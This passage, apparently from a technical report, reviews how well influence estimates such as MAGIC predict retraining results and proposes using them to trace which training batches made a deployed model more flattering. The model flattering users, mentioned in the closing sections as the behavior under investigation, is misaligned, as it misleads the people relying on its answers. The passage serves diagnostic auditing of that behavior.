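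Errors also build up over the steps that remain after the suspect example. In another GPT-2 test, with longer text sequences, doubling the training data raised the number of steps from 48 to 96. The correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.33 at the highest learning rate, but only from 0.81 to 0.79 at the lowest. In small classifiers of handwritten digits, the estimates ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly when the batch came near the end of training, whatever the learning rate.

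Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that predicts, without retraining, which estimates have the largest errors. On the digit classifiers, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors. If this also holds for language models, an investigator could use the formula to decide which estimates most need checking by replay.

### Full runs and short windows

The tests of MAGIC and AdamW-influence on language models all started from a pretrained model. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC on models that learned arithmetic from scratch. The models had 86 million or 152 million weights and trained on a mixture of web text and arithmetic in four formats, such as worked examples and lines of code. The test was 200 problems that required adding and then multiplying, an order the training data never used.

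MAGIC failed on the smaller model's full run of 30,518 steps. As MAGIC worked backward through the run, the slope grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step. At 0.5%, a value that starts at 1 exceeds the largest FP32 number after about 18,000 steps. In the end, 44.7% of the scores were infinite or undefined.

Lee and colleagues then limited the size of the slope during the backward pass, which left the trained model unchanged. This made all the scores finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another. Each figure comes from only 12 retrained models, too few for even a correlation of 0.5 to be statistically significant. The test gives no evidence that the full-run scores work, but it is too small to rule out a moderate correlation.

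The estimates predicted replay much better over short training windows. Lee and colleagues trained a saved checkpoint of the larger model for 100 more steps on new data and estimated how each block of 512 tokens affected the resulting model. They then retrained the window 48 times, each time leaving out a random 1% of the blocks.

| Test problems solved at the start of the window | Median LDS |
|---|---|
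| 0 of 200 | 0.99 |
| 17 of 200 | 0.86 |
| 89 of 200 | 0.99 |
| 174 of 200 | 0.99 |

Lee and colleagues also tried a simpler estimate in two windows, comparing gradients only at the start of each window, and it reached just 0.21 and 0.13. Accounting for the later steps therefore made a large difference, even over such a short window.

Accuracy can fall quickly as windows get longer. For the smaller model with batches of 256 blocks, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 for windows of 100 steps, 0.28 for 200 steps and −0.08 for 400. Smaller batches also gave worse results, but those windows had more steps as well, so Lee and colleagues don't name either batch size or the number of steps as the main cause.

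### Scores that did not carry over to other runs

Lee and colleagues also scored the same blocks in runs with a different seed, batch size or optimizer. Correlations between runs were at most 0.09, and the top 5% of blocks overlapped about as much as expected by chance.

This is consistent with the high LDS, because each estimate predicts a replay of one particular run. But an accurate estimator also predicts the disturbance that any removal causes, so it has the same weakness as a single replay.

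The estimates make it easier for the company to compare the suspect examples with thousands of unrelated examples from the same steps, because one backward pass scores every block in the window. If many of the unrelated examples score as high, the suspect examples' score is weak evidence about their content.

Results were more consistent for formats than for single blocks. While the larger model was learning the skill, worked examples and isolated arithmetic facts were about two to three times as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the data overall. They were overrepresented by about the same amount among the most harmful 5%. Similar patterns appeared in other runs.

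Adding up the scores could still have misled an investigator about the effect of a whole format. Worked examples had an average score close to zero because their helpful and harmful scores nearly canceled. But when Lee and colleagues removed all the worked examples from a longer run with eight passes through the data, the model solved none of the 200 problems. When they removed the same number of random blocks instead, it solved 148 on average. The two experiments differ in length and in what they measure, so this doesn't directly test the estimates, but it shows why a sum near zero is not enough to conclude that an entire update had little effect.

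Each format's share of the most helpful blocks was a better guide. Ranking the four arithmetic formats by this share gave the same order as the removals did, although a random ordering of the four would match one time in 24.

### Using estimates to choose what to replay

These results support using estimates to shortlist suspect batches within a short window, then using replay to confirm them. The company could first test its saved checkpoints to find when flattery increased. It would then compute estimates from the last checkpoint before the increase, using flattery at the end of the window as the score.

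A window is short if it contains few steps, however many days it covers. If a daily update takes 300 steps, a 100-step window covers a third of one update. If the company used batches of 4 million tokens, each update would take 25 steps and the same window would cover four days. With 300-step updates, the estimates can point to suspect examples within an update, but a comparison of 16 updates would span 4,800 steps, far more than the windows Lee and colleagues tested.

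The company can measure the LDS on its own model before relying on the ranking. Retraining a 100-step window 48 times would take about 54 GPU-hours if a daily update has 300 steps. A high score would justify using the ranking to choose suspects. But removing a concentrated group of flattering conversations may affect the model differently from removing a random 1% of the data, so the company should also test a few removals of similar conversations.

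The window's estimates apply to the model at the end of the window, so a deletion replay to the end of the update history is still necessary to find the effect on the finished model. The replay also includes interactions that a sum of separate estimates leaves out, because it removes the whole suspect batch. Like a frozen-log replay, the estimates hold the later data fixed.

None of these papers tests the estimates on a long history of separate updates, where the learning rate may rise again with every update, the optimizer's averages may restart, and the type of data may change. The language models in these tests had at most about 2 billion weights, and Deng and colleagues list reinforcement learning among the areas they did not test. All the comparisons with retraining measured loss on fixed examples, not behavior in generated answers. A low estimate should therefore not be used to rule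 out an effect from an old batch.

The company can start to fill this gap with replays it runs anyway. If it records the estimate before each deletion replay, it can later see how the estimate's accuracy changes with the number of updates since the suspect batch. It should also replay some batches with low estimates, because replaying only the top suspects would never reveal a cause with a low estimate.
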